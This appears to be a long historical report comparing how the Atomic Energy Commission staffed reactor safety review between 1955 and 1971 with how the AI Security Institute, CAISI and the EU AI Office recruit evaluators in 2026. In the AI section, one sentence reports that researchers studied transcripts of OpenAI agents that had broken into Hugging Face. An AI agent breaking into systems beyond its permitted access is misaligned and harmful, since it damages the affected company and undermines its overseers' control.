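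Without a list of who left and when, it is hard to say whether members served longer after 1957 than before. According to the NRC's 2024 page *ACRS Membership*, members normally serve no more than three terms, which is up to twelve years. Presumably some members want to stay longer, since the limit would otherwise have little purpose.

In 1977, Congress told the committee to set up two-year fellowships for engineers and scientists who would help the members with reviews. By then the committee was advising the NRC.

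### Cut back to the legal minimum

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC. He told the agency to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum needed to meet its legal obligations. Anderson may not have foreseen that the 1957 amendment would protect the committee from such an order. Before the amendment, no statute required the committee to exist, so the agency could have eliminated it entirely.

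The committee narrowed its work well before the NRC changed its rules. PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review* summarizes the notice for a November 2025 meeting at which members were to review the plant planned for Kemmerer, Wyoming, another sodium-cooled fast reactor. According to the notice, the committee would concentrate on "truly novel and noteworthy" issues and take on other work only if the NRC directed it to.

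The rule the NRC published in November 2026 makes these limits more permanent. The Vanguard USA reports that the agency will no longer have to send license renewal applications to the committee. The committee will also stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years, and its reviews will not cover a plant's defenses against attack or emergency planning outside the plant. The NRC can still ask the committee for a particular study.

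The members also lose the right to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. This may matter more to a prospective member than the shorter list of reviews. A guaranteed reply takes little effort and shows advisers that somebody has read their advice. But a reviewer who now gives up about 100 days a year might be glad to spend fewer of them on license renewals.

The NRC expects the changes to save about $390,000 a year, at a discount rate of 7 percent. That is a small sum for a national regulator, and in its announcement, carried by Newsroom America, the agency put more emphasis on meeting the order's licensing deadlines. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supported the rule in the announcement and said the committee was well placed to remain "a science-based committee of experts".

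Some members of Congress have doubts about the wider program of changes. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a letter asking the NRC's chairman to explain how the agency had developed 27 sets of new rules under the order, and what part the safeguards committee had played. The House has passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, which would write the order's limits on the safeguards committee into law. If the Senate also passes it, a later president could not restore the committee's wider duties by withdrawing the order alone.

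## The regulatory staff and its standing beside reactor development, 1955 to 1971

Members of the safeguards committee served part-time while working at universities and companies. The regulatory staff did the same kind of reviewing full-time. An engineer who wanted to work on reactors for the Commission could help oversee them as a regulator or help build them in the Division of Reactor Development. Because both jobs were in the same agency, comparing them is fairer than comparing a commissioner with a weapons designer.

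### Harold Price's division

In October 1954 the general manager, Kenneth Nichols, put Harold Price, a lawyer, in charge of planning the new licensing system. Price had worked for the Department of Agriculture and the War Production Board before he became the Commission's chief lawyer at Oak Ridge in 1947. His group proposed a Division of Civilian Application, and he became its director in 1955. The division wrote regulations and issued licenses, but it also helped companies enter the nuclear business, so only some of its posts were oversight roles.

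Price did not expect to need many scientists. As Mazuzan and Walker recount, he told the commissioners that his staff should know enough to understand applicants and send them to the right office. Other divisions, including reactor development, would do the technical analysis. Willard Libby approved the plan on the understanding that Price's people would "take care of the paper work and serve as the focal point". He was mainly worried that a division with such a broad name would try to take over promotional work that belonged to the rest of the agency.

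From April 1955 the Commission's new full-time hazards staff worked under Alfonso Tammaro, the assistant general manager for research and industrial development, who said he needed the extra responsibility "like I need a hole in the head". The staff moved to Price's division in September, when it consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year it had fourteen professionals and five clerical assistants, so Price could evidently find people when he had posts to fill.

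### The first recruits

| Recruit | Training | Came from | Regulatory post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Pittman | Chemical engineering | The Commission's Production Division | Deputy director, 1955 |
| Charles Luke | Chemical engineering | The Commission's classification office; earlier Syracuse University | Technical assistant to Price, 1955 |
| Rogers McCullough | Chemistry | Monsanto, on leave | Deputy director for hazards, 1956–57 |
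| Clifford Beck | Physics | North Carolina State College | Scientific adviser, then chief of hazards evaluation |
| Peter Morris | Physics | Jobs in the nuclear industry and the Commission | Director of reactor licensing by 1966 |

Beck is the best example of a scientist who gave up an academic career for full-time reviewing. After working on the Manhattan Project, he had chaired the physics department at North Carolina State, started its campus reactor and built a program that awarded the first doctorates in nuclear engineering. Because of the reactor, he had been an applicant before Teller's panel. He came to Washington on leave and by the end of 1956 had agreed, at Price's request, to stay permanently. Bacher, by contrast, had gone back to a university after two and a half years as a commissioner.

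Lewis Strauss encouraged the Commission to recruit McCullough, who came for only about a year, on leave from Monsanto. He remained chairman of the safeguards committee during that time. Some of its members worried about this, and they had reason to, because he was helping to run the staff whose work the committee was supposed to judge independently.

By 1962 Pittman had moved to the development side of the agency and was director of the Division of Reactor Development, so working for Price had not ruined his chances of a senior job there. But he was never mainly a reviewer, and once Price had a second deputy for hazards, Pittman worked mostly on promoting atomic energy.

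The men who joined the regulatory staff in 1955 and 1956 already had connections with the nuclear program, and the Commission had few other places to recruit. Mazuzan and Walker write that technical people were scarce in 1954, when members of the Joint Committee briefly considered separate agencies for development and regulation. The two agencies would have had to compete for the same people.

### How large the staff was

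| Date | Number | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 1955 | 2 | Hazards professionals |
| End of 1955 | 143 | Price's whole division, including 58 people at Oak Ridge |
| 1956 | 14 | Hazards professionals |
| 1960 | 15 | Engineers and physicists in the two reactor review branches |
| 1964 | 32 | Engineers reviewing reactor applications |
| 1964 | 339 | Whole regulatory staff |
| End of 1967 | More than 64 | Engineers reviewing reactor applications |
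| 1971 | 540 | Whole regulatory staff |

The number of reactor reviewers hardly changed between 1956 and 1960. Mazuzan and Walker think there were enough of them for the applications then coming in, so the lack of growth is not evidence that recruiting had failed.

The figures for the 1960s come from Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992). The Commission had about 7,000 employees throughout that decade, not counting contractors' workers. Regulators made up about 5 percent of them in 1964 and nearly 8 percent in 1971. These percentages do not directly compare regulation with reactor development, because the total also includes people who worked on weapons and other programs. Contractors, who did most of the development work, had about 125,000 employees in 1969.

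The regulatory staff also included inspectors. In the 1950s a Division of Inspection oversaw the Commission's own employees and contractors as well as its licensees, much as an inspector general does in the armed forces. A separate Division of Compliance took over the licensees in 1960. At first its field inspectors worked for the local operations offices, which also managed the Commission's contractors, so an inspector who wanted a career in regulation still had a boss with other priorities.

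### A director who reported to the commissioners

In December 1957 Price lost his promotional duties and became head of a Division of Licensing and Regulation. In 1959 the Commission created an assistant general manager for regulation and safety, and William Finan, a former Budget Bureau official, took the post. Regulation now had a higher-ranking representative, but Price needed Finan's agreement to take a question to the general manager or the commissioners.

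Loren Olson, a commissioner and the agency's former general counsel, proposed removing both layers. Thirteen officers already reported to the general manager, A. R. Luedecke, and Olson thought Luedecke could no longer give regulation the informed attention it needed. He also thought it wrong in principle for officials responsible for operations and promotion to supervise the regulators. Luedecke objected that the change was premature and would create red tape. The commissioners adopted the proposal anyway, and in March 1961 Price became director of regulation, reporting directly to them.

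This was a gain in rank, but Price could not always use it. Once the Commission announced a hearing on a reactor, staff who had worked on the case could not discuss it privately with the commissioners. The rule protected applicants and opponents from secret lobbying, but it also kept Price from privately explaining the safety issues to the commissioners when they reviewed the decisions from these hearings. He spent years trying to have the rule relaxed, and the commissioners eventually allowed private discussion in uncontested cases.

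It is hard to show that the new arrangement helped recruiting. The number of reactor reviewers roughly doubled between 1960 and 1964, but the workload and much else were also changing, so the reorganization may have had little to do with it. Supporters of the reorganization had argued mainly that it would make regulation more effective and credible.

### Part-time experts for the licensing boards

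Congress had required public hearings on reactors since 1957. Hearing examiners, who were lawyers trained in administrative procedure, ran them. The first, Samuel Jensch, came from the Federal Power Commission. He had to be satisfied that a reactor was safe but could not consult the staff's engineers privately, and he sometimes sent doubtful questions back to the safeguards committee, as he did with Yankee's design changes.

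In 1961 the Joint Committee's staff proposed a full-time licensing board with three members, two of them scientists or engineers. The President would appoint them to terms of five or six years. Olson opposed the idea because he thought that judging a case on its record took legal skill. At a hearing that June, he admitted that the examiner already had a technical assistant. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, asked him, "What if you gave him one more technical assistant and called it a Board?" Olson thought this had a lot of merit, as long as the board stayed under the Commission's authority.

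Under a compromise that Congress passed in August 1962, the Commission would choose a hearing examiner and two technical experts from a panel for each case. According to Mazuzan and Walker, fifteen people "finally agreed to serve", which may mean that others refused. Eleven of them were part-time technical members. Five worked at the Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Lawrence laboratories or for the contractor in Idaho. Four were at universities, including Abel Wolman of Johns Hopkins, who had served on Teller's panel. The other two were a retired Du Pont engineer and Richard Doan, who had managed Phillips Petroleum's atomic energy division and served on the safeguards committee.

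The Commission had its experts within about three months. A full-time board would have needed only two technical members, but they would have had to give up their jobs for years. Part-time boards were easier to staff, but they brought back people who depended on the Commission. Nearly half of the first eleven technical members worked for the Commission's contractors, although Walker calls the boards' technical members outsiders. The reactors they judged, however, were ones that other companies wanted to build.

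The boards' work soon became narrower. In 1965 the Commission asked a panel under William Mitchell, another former general counsel, how to speed up licensing. Apart from Manson Benedict of MIT, its members were senior employees of, or consultants to, utilities and reactor manufacturers. They complained that the boards were starting to repeat the technical review that the staff and the safeguards committee had already done, and said this made "no real contribution to reactor safety". The Commission then told the boards not to do a new technical review in uncontested cases, and discouraged it in contested ones. In most cases, a physicist who had joined a board to work on technical problems would now check whether others had reviewed them properly.

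### From Germantown to Bethesda

In June 1963 the regulatory staff moved out of the Commission's headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to rented offices in Bethesda, eighteen miles to the south. The immediate reason was a shortage of space. The regulators had to set up their own mail, travel and record-keeping systems and could no longer walk down the hall to ask a reactor developer a question.

Walker treats the regulators' move from Germantown to Bethesda as a sign of low status as well as separation. But Seaborg, the commission's chairman, recalls in *Introduction to the Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (1988) that the commissioners spent most of their time at an office near the White House. Germantown was about thirty miles from downtown Washington and Bethesda was much closer, so the move took the regulators away from the reactor developers but brought them nearer to the commissioners they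 reported to. It's unclear whether the move affected recruiting.

### Evidence of a prestige gap

Walker, a historian writing two decades later, says that other offices saw regulation as "something of a backwater" beside the more glamorous work on weapons and reactors. They accepted that safety was vital but feared that zealous regulators might interfere with their programs, so it suited them to keep the regulatory staff isolated, small and overworked. This summary describes the views of those offices, and an engineer looking for a job may have seen regulation differently.

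In 1967 Seaborg estimated that the commissioners spent only about a sixth of their time on regulation. He later counted the meetings he had presided over in ten and a half years. About 500 of roughly 1,700 informal meetings on daily business dealt only with regulation, as did about 100 of roughly 850 formal meetings, or nearly a quarter of the total. Regulation thus took up a small part of the commissioners' time, but that part was much larger than the regulatory staff's share of the agency's employees.

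Individual commissioners also specialized. According to Seaborg, Leland Haworth, Gerald Tape and Clarence Larson concentrated on weapons and research, while regulation went to two lawyers, Olson and then Ramey, who joined the Commission in 1962. Theos Thompson of MIT, who had reviewed reactors for the safeguards committee, specialized in weapons and civilian nuclear power as a commissioner. The scientists may have found regulation less interesting, or they may have left it to lawyers because so much of it involved hearings and rules.

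Ramey was an influential supporter of regulation and took a more sustained interest in it than any other commissioner. He also looked after the interests of civilian nuclear power, and in 1966 an industry official called him "industry's best friend on the Commission." He worried about a major accident, but also about rules that would burden the industry unnecessarily.

Reactor builders had more impressive work to show visitors than a reviewer who had prevented an accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program jointly with the Commission, once took the commissioners on an overnight cruise in a nuclear submarine, where they held one of their regular meetings. Between 1961 and 1971 the country commissioned more than eighty nuclear submarines.

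In reactor safety, the staff began with less prestige than the safeguards committee. Walker thinks the gap narrowed as the staff grew and became more capable. By 1965 the Mitchell panel was praising the staff's "high caliber" and wanted the public to know that the staff's review was the most thorough. The panel's members had a reason to speak well of the staff, because they wanted fewer reviews by everyone else. Even so, senior people in the industry are unlikely to have relied on reviewers they thought incompetent.

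### Who controlled the experiments

The regulators depended on the reactor developers for much of their evidence. Price's Division of Safety Standards took part in safety research, but the Division of Reactor Development managed most of the experiments. From late 1964 its director was Milton Shaw, an engineer who had worked for Rickover and whose main project was the breeder reactor. Experiments that reviewers wanted, such as tests of whether emergency cooling would work in a large ordinary reactor, had to compete with Shaw's other priorities. The Mitchell panel asked for better coordination between the two sides in planning this research.

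A reviewer could reject an applicant's calculation, but he could not order the test that would settle the matter. This was probably a more serious drawback for a good engineer than working in Bethesda. In the Detroit reactor case, reviewers had already had to wait for experiments that other people ran.

### What a reviewer did

The staff's work began before a company applied, with informal meetings about possible sites and what the application should contain. When the application arrived, the staff checked that it was complete, sent a copy to the safeguards committee, and then examined the company's hazards report. In 1960 one or two people were in charge of each project, though they could ask specialists for help. They usually found something missing or unsatisfactory, and held a series of meetings with the company and the reactor's manufacturer to resolve the problems. The staff also consulted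 the Geological Survey, the Weather Bureau and the Fish and Wildlife Service before writing a safety evaluation for the hearing. They reviewed the plant again before the company could run it.

Some of the paperwork must have been tedious. Robert Lowenstein, who helped write the first regulations in 1955, later remembered a massive workload, long overtime and how many secretaries resigned. But the technical questions could be interesting. In December 1962 the Consolidated Edison Company applied to build the largest power reactor in the world at Ravenswood, in Queens, on the East River. The Commission's sample calculation for a reactor of that power placed it at least 21.5 miles from the nearest town of about 25,000 people. At Ravenswood, five million people lived or worked within five miles during the day. The staff had to decide whether any combination of safety equipment could make up for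 having so many people nearby.

David Okrent's career also suggests that reviewing could hold a scientist's interest. By 1982 Okrent, an engineering professor, had served on the safeguards committee longer than anyone else, according to Starr (1982), in *Fission Decisions*. He also wrote a nearly 1,100-page history of reactor safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference* lists earthquakes, reactor sites and failures of the shutdown system among its subjects. The staff worked on the same problems, though Okrent did so part-time while keeping his university job.

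The staff also had more power than their rank in the agency suggests. No company took an application to a hearing if the staff opposed it, so an unsatisfied engineer could delay a very expensive project. Walker describes the regulators resisting pressure from the industry and from inside the Commission to allow reactors in cities. The Commission never formally banned urban reactors, but in practice it kept them out of the most crowded places, and the Ravenswood reactor was never built.

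### Too many applications

In the mid-1960s, electric companies began ordering reactors much faster than the Commission had expected. Many of the new plants were far larger than any then running, and manufacturers had extrapolated their designs from smaller ones. Reviewers therefore had more applications to read, and each one took longer. In November 1966 Peter Morris, the new director of reactor licensing, complained that his staff was already "swamped".

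A year later he told a meeting of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, that his staff could grant an uncontested construction permit within seven months if it received a perfect application, which it never had. By 1970 the average review took more than eighteen months. The Mitchell panel had hoped in 1965 to cut the whole wait for a permit from at least a year to about six months.

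At first the Commission responded by hiring. It had 32 engineers reviewing reactor applications in 1964 and more than twice as many by the end of 1967. Then Presidents Johnson and Nixon limited federal spending and hiring, and from 1968 the regulatory staff hardly grew. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff increased by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection cases increased by about 600 percent, so each employee had, on average, between four and five times as many cases as before. In 1969 Seaborg appealed personally to Nixon for money to hire more regulators, with little success. He later recalled that he "didn't win a single point" in his one chance to argue about the budget with Nixon.

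The reviewers got little thanks for the extra work. One utility executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". In 1968 Representative Craig Hosmer suggested to an industry audience, half in jest, that Congress abolish the safeguards committee, and was surprised by a standing ovation. Opponents of nuclear power thought the regulators were too friendly to the industry. In January 1971 Price lamented that the public saw his staff, the safeguards committee and the licensing boards as "part of the nuclear power promotional effort". In a short history of its predecessor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission largely agrees with the critics on one point, blaming the Atomic Energy Commission's loss of credibility on the priority it gave to weapons and promotion.

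### Why there weren't more regulators

Hiring limits best explain the shortage after 1968. When the Commission could add posts, as in 1955–56 and 1964–67, it filled them quickly. The staff more than doubled in about three years, so people were willing to join. The totals don't show how many candidates refused, how long posts stayed vacant, or whether Morris had to accept less experienced engineers than he wanted.

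A shortage of nuclear engineers was a more serious problem in the 1950s, when hardly anyone outside the program had worked on a power reactor. By the late 1960s the Commission's fellowships had trained many more people, though reactor manufacturers and utilities also wanted to hire them. In 1969 and 1970 budget cuts forced the Commission and its contractors to lay off hundreds of workers in operations and development, while the regulatory staff had no layoffs. Some of those workers might have made good reviewers, but Price had few posts to offer them. Walker mentions a continuing shortage of qualified professionals on the staff, which could reflect the hiring limits as much as a lack of candidates.

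Low pay is a poor explanation for any preference for reactor development over regulation, because the same federal pay rules covered both. But it may well have kept engineers at General Electric or the national laboratories from joining either staff. Testing that would require comparing reviewers' salaries with what those employers paid people with similar experience. McCullough's year of leave from Monsanto suggests that he did not want to leave industry for good, despite his strong interest in safety, but he may have had reasons other than money.

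The regulatory staff's low status probably affected its budget and access to research more than individuals' willingness to take the job. Dull work and weak authority are less convincing explanations, because companies had to satisfy the reviewers, who faced some of the hardest engineering problems in the program. Some ambitious engineers might still have preferred to design reactors themselves, but headcounts can't measure how many.

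Price ran regulation for seventeen years, which suggests that the job could keep a capable lawyer, if not necessarily a scientist. Late in 1971, after a federal court ordered the Commission to consider the full environmental effects of nuclear plants, its new chairman, James Schlesinger, reorganized and enlarged the regulatory staff.

In 1970 Price and Seaborg remarked that the Commission had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulatory agency might be appropriate "in five or ten years". Congress created one in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which also transferred the safeguards committee to it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

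## How AI oversight bodies recruit, compared with the Commission's record

Harold Price's regulatory staff had to compete with General Electric and the national laboratories for engineers. Governments hiring people to judge advanced AI systems now compete with the companies that build those systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office all hire technical staff for this work. Most of these oversight roles involve review, because the staff test or supervise models that other people train.

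### The AI Security Institute

The British government launched the AI Security Institute in 2023. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advertisement for a new director. The director would share leadership with a chief research officer and earn between £100,000 and £162,500.

Some technical staff earn about as much. A 2025 advertisement copied by the job site Jobijoba offered £145,000 for a level 7 post at the AI Security Institute, made up of £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The allowance counts as ordinary pay, but the institute's *Careers* page says the employer's pension contribution is based on the base salary alone.

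The institute also needed a way around the usual hiring rules. It told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British government hiring, that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. British law lets the regulator exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes how the regulator began granting "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified types of role. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioral interviews, and the regulator monitored the results. In 1946 Congress had let the Atomic Energy Commission make this kind of exception without outside approval. The British regulator presents the arrangement as a success, but it doesn't report how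 many people the institute hired this way or how long they stayed.

Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from AI companies. In an earlier description of its staff, the institute said that Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and that its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It said the technical staff had worked in industry, universities and nonprofits but did not give the share from each.

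Some of these leaders have since left. The institute now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

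### CAISI and its directors

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If that comparison uses the British institute's figure of 200 staff, CAISI would have fewer than 70.

NIST's February advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 a year. In a notice for a similar post, NIST used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when it has a severe shortage of candidates. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a power of the same name in 2024. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years, but it could also require a one-year trial, after which the employee would lose the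 job unless officials certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. That condition might deter a researcher with a secure job at a company.

CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but he was gone within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department instead said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding.

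His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had asked some of the center's leaders to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

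### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in January 2024. That May, it planned to employ more than 140 people there (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*). In December, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who was arguing for a much larger office, counted only about 85 staff, of whom about 30 were working on the EU's AI Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). The trade news site Forkast has since put the total at roughly 165, so the office has probably passed its original target, though that count is unofficial.

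The EU AI Office struggled to recruit senior technical people. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Recent job advertisements had offered salaries the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax.

Even with more hiring, the EU AI Office may have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office now has about 165 people for all of its work.

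| Body | Staff in 2026 | Advertised technical pay | Legal power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | About 200 | £145,000 at level 7 (2025) | None directly |
| CAISI | Probably fewer than 70 | $121,785–$197,200 (2026) | None |
| EU AI Office | Roughly 165 | $55,000–$120,000 (2025) | Information, access, corrective measures, fines |

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

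On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown of AI development. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that part of his plan was to give independent auditors the same access to advanced models as the company's own employees. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

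These auditors would review work at close range, as the health physicists at Hanford did, but the company would not employ them, so they would have less to fear from its managers. They would still depend on the managers for access, and access alone would not let them stop anything.

The most obvious supplier is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In the summer of 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, studied more than 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents that had broken into the software company Hugging Face. Few organizations have done similar work, and demand could grow quickly. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump, which the Associated Press reported also covers external auditors.

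METR's recruits may come from the companies it checks. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He liked his old job but thought there was a terrifying chance that AI would cause immense harm within five years. For the early Commission, there is little evidence of this kind, in which a named scientist chose oversight over specific alternatives and said why. But Engels is one person, and the news covered him because such choices are unusual.

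Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill under which CAISI would license private auditors. According to Transformer, companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Congress made a similar choice in 1957, when it required the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review reactors but refused it a veto.

### Pay and length of service

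In 1946 a commissioner earned about as much as the managers he supervised, and many of the scientists the Commission wanted worked at universities. For an AI researcher, the alternative to government is often a job at a company. Transformer reported in its article on the EU office that technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn seven-figure packages. CAISI's highest advertised salary is about a fifth of $1 million, and the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000. A better offer helped Carroll Wilson find field managers in 1947, but an agency can't close a gap this large with one more exception to the pay rules.

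Britain's AI Security Institute built a technical staff of more than 100 while paying far less than the companies do, so money clearly doesn't decide every case. In its September 2026 advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, the institute told candidates about its direct lines to the Prime Minister's office and its work with developers and governments. It also offers access to several companies' models before their release. An employee of one AI company doesn't normally see its competitors' unreleased models, so the institute can satisfy a curiosity that a higher salary can't. Curiosity about secret work also drew Lee DuBridge to the General Advisory Committee (GAC).

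The Commission got its most eminent scientists by asking for little of their time, whereas the AI bodies mostly offer full-time jobs for a few years. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and that this would take money (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The British institute expects its director to stay at least three years, though this isn't binding. Bacher served about two and a half years on similarly informal terms, but he could return to a professorship in a field where a few years' absence was tolerable, while AI researchers may worry more about falling behind.

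The closest equivalent to the GAC is probably the EU's scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whose two-year terms began in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. CAISI has also invited guest researchers, in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Part-time service would suit a professor better than a company researcher, whose employer is unlikely to let him spend a few weeks a year inspecting a rival's secrets and then come back. It can also keep some of the experience of people who can no longer do the full-time job, as Leung's move to the vice-chairmanship shows.

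### Clearance and past employers

The Commission needed an FBI investigation of everyone it hired. The British institute's checks depend on the job, and some posts need no national security vetting. The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work, but the ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from California might therefore be eligible for some jobs at the institute but not others. NIST's notice lists a drug test and a financial disclosure among its conditions, but not a clearance.

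Burns's case looks more like the loyalty disputes of the 1940s than any of these rules do. If the Washington Post's account is right, officials objected to his connection with Anthropic, not to anything he had done in the new job. They needed no formal charge, and Burns had no board to appeal to, although scientists in the Commission's program had one from 1948. The Commission, however, treated experience at Los Alamos as one of the best qualifications an adviser could have, whereas Burns apparently lost the directorship because of his experience at a leading AI company. If other candidates expect the same treatment, the government will lose many of the people who know most about how the models are made. Fall, the second choice, avoided that problem because his background was in government science, but he didn't stay either.

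### Shares instead of contracts

A professor who advised the Commission did not earn more when his university won a bigger contract. AI companies, however, often pay employees partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which typically vests after they have stayed for a set time. An employee's wealth can then depend on what investors think of the company, and a bad safety review might reduce it.

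The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he was worried about AI safety, two months before any of his equity vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). Coxon did not leave to join an oversight body, but a researcher who did would also have to choose between resigning early without the shares and waiting for them, which would give him a financial interest in a company he was supposed to judge.

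NIST requires its technical recruits to report their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterward, but disclosure alone doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Under the law that replaced the old waiver for advisers in 1962, an official with shares in OpenAI generally needs permission to take a substantial part in judging its models. He might also have a stake in tests of Anthropic's models, because a competitor's failure could raise the value of his shares. There are only a few leading companies, so an official who had to step aside from all such cases would have little left to review. Requiring recruits to sell their shares would be simpler, but shares in private companies can be hard to sell.

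### Power to stop work

Of the three bodies, the EU AI Office seems to offer the lowest salaries but has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models and require companies to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The hiring difficulties described in Transformer came before these powers took effect, so it is too early to tell whether the powers will attract people.

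The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, but companies take its findings seriously enough to publish them. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both listed vulnerabilities found by the institute in documents about recent models, but listed none found by CAISI.

In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CAISI seems to have tested one of them shortly beforehand, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, which depended much more on a struggle among the President's advisers. President Truman overruled the GAC on the hydrogen bomb, but the Commission had at least asked for its opinion first.

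CAISI's staff can't easily appeal to the public either, because in June the administration stopped them from publishing their assessments of models. Reviewers without a veto can still make it embarrassing to ignore them, but only if people can read their reports. The reactor safety advisers had a similar problem until 1957, when Congress ordered that their reports be made public.

### Where the comparison is weak

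The most important difference is who owns the technology. The government owned the nuclear materials, which let Bacher inspect the stock himself in 1947 and later let the Commission enforce its reviewers' advice by withholding uranium. Private companies own the leading AI models and the computers that train them, and oversight staff in London and Washington see the models because the companies agree to show them. Recruiters therefore can't promise scientists access to a model, since its owner may decide not to share it.

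The government also paid for most nuclear research in the 1940s, so it could influence what universities and contractors offered scientists, as well as setting its own offers. Modern governments can still fund research; the British institute's Alignment Project, for example, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. But a government can't make companies pay their researchers less, and anyone it trains in AI safety may go to work for those companies.

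Timing helped the Commission too. The Manhattan Project had trained a large group of physicists who returned to universities when the war ended, just before the Commission needed them. By contrast, companies are still competing to hire AI researchers, so an oversight body usually has to persuade them to leave careers building AI. However, alarm now seems to push a few people, such as Engels, toward oversight, whereas the Korean War drew Hans Bethe back to building weapons in 1950.

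Many of the Commission's advisers had also joined partly to help decide what it built. The staff of the AI bodies don't decide which models a company trains, and no government job today offers quite that influence over the technology. This makes the GAC a poor guide to how many AI researchers would agree to review other people's work. The reactor reviewers are a better guide. The regulatory staff also filled its posts quickly whenever it was allowed to hire, even though regulation had low standing in the agency.

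The two roles are still not completely separate in the United States. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) put the spread and adoption of AI through the American economy first among CAISI's focus areas, which also include secure deployment and competition with China. This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's double role, but CAISI's conflict is milder because it doesn't build AI models.

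### Banks, laboratories and other models

Some proposals for AI oversight are modeled on bodies other than the Commission. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an independent, industry-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body would probably be exempt from federal pay scales, which might make it much easier to hire from AI companies. Its independence would be harder to defend if the companies also chose its leaders or funded it. In nuclear oversight, the industry's advisers were already pressing for shorter safety reviews in 1965.

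According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed transferring CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War Department. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, both of which might appeal to researchers. Moving there would take CAISI's reviewers out of a department whose main purpose is economic growth, but into one that builds nuclear weapons.
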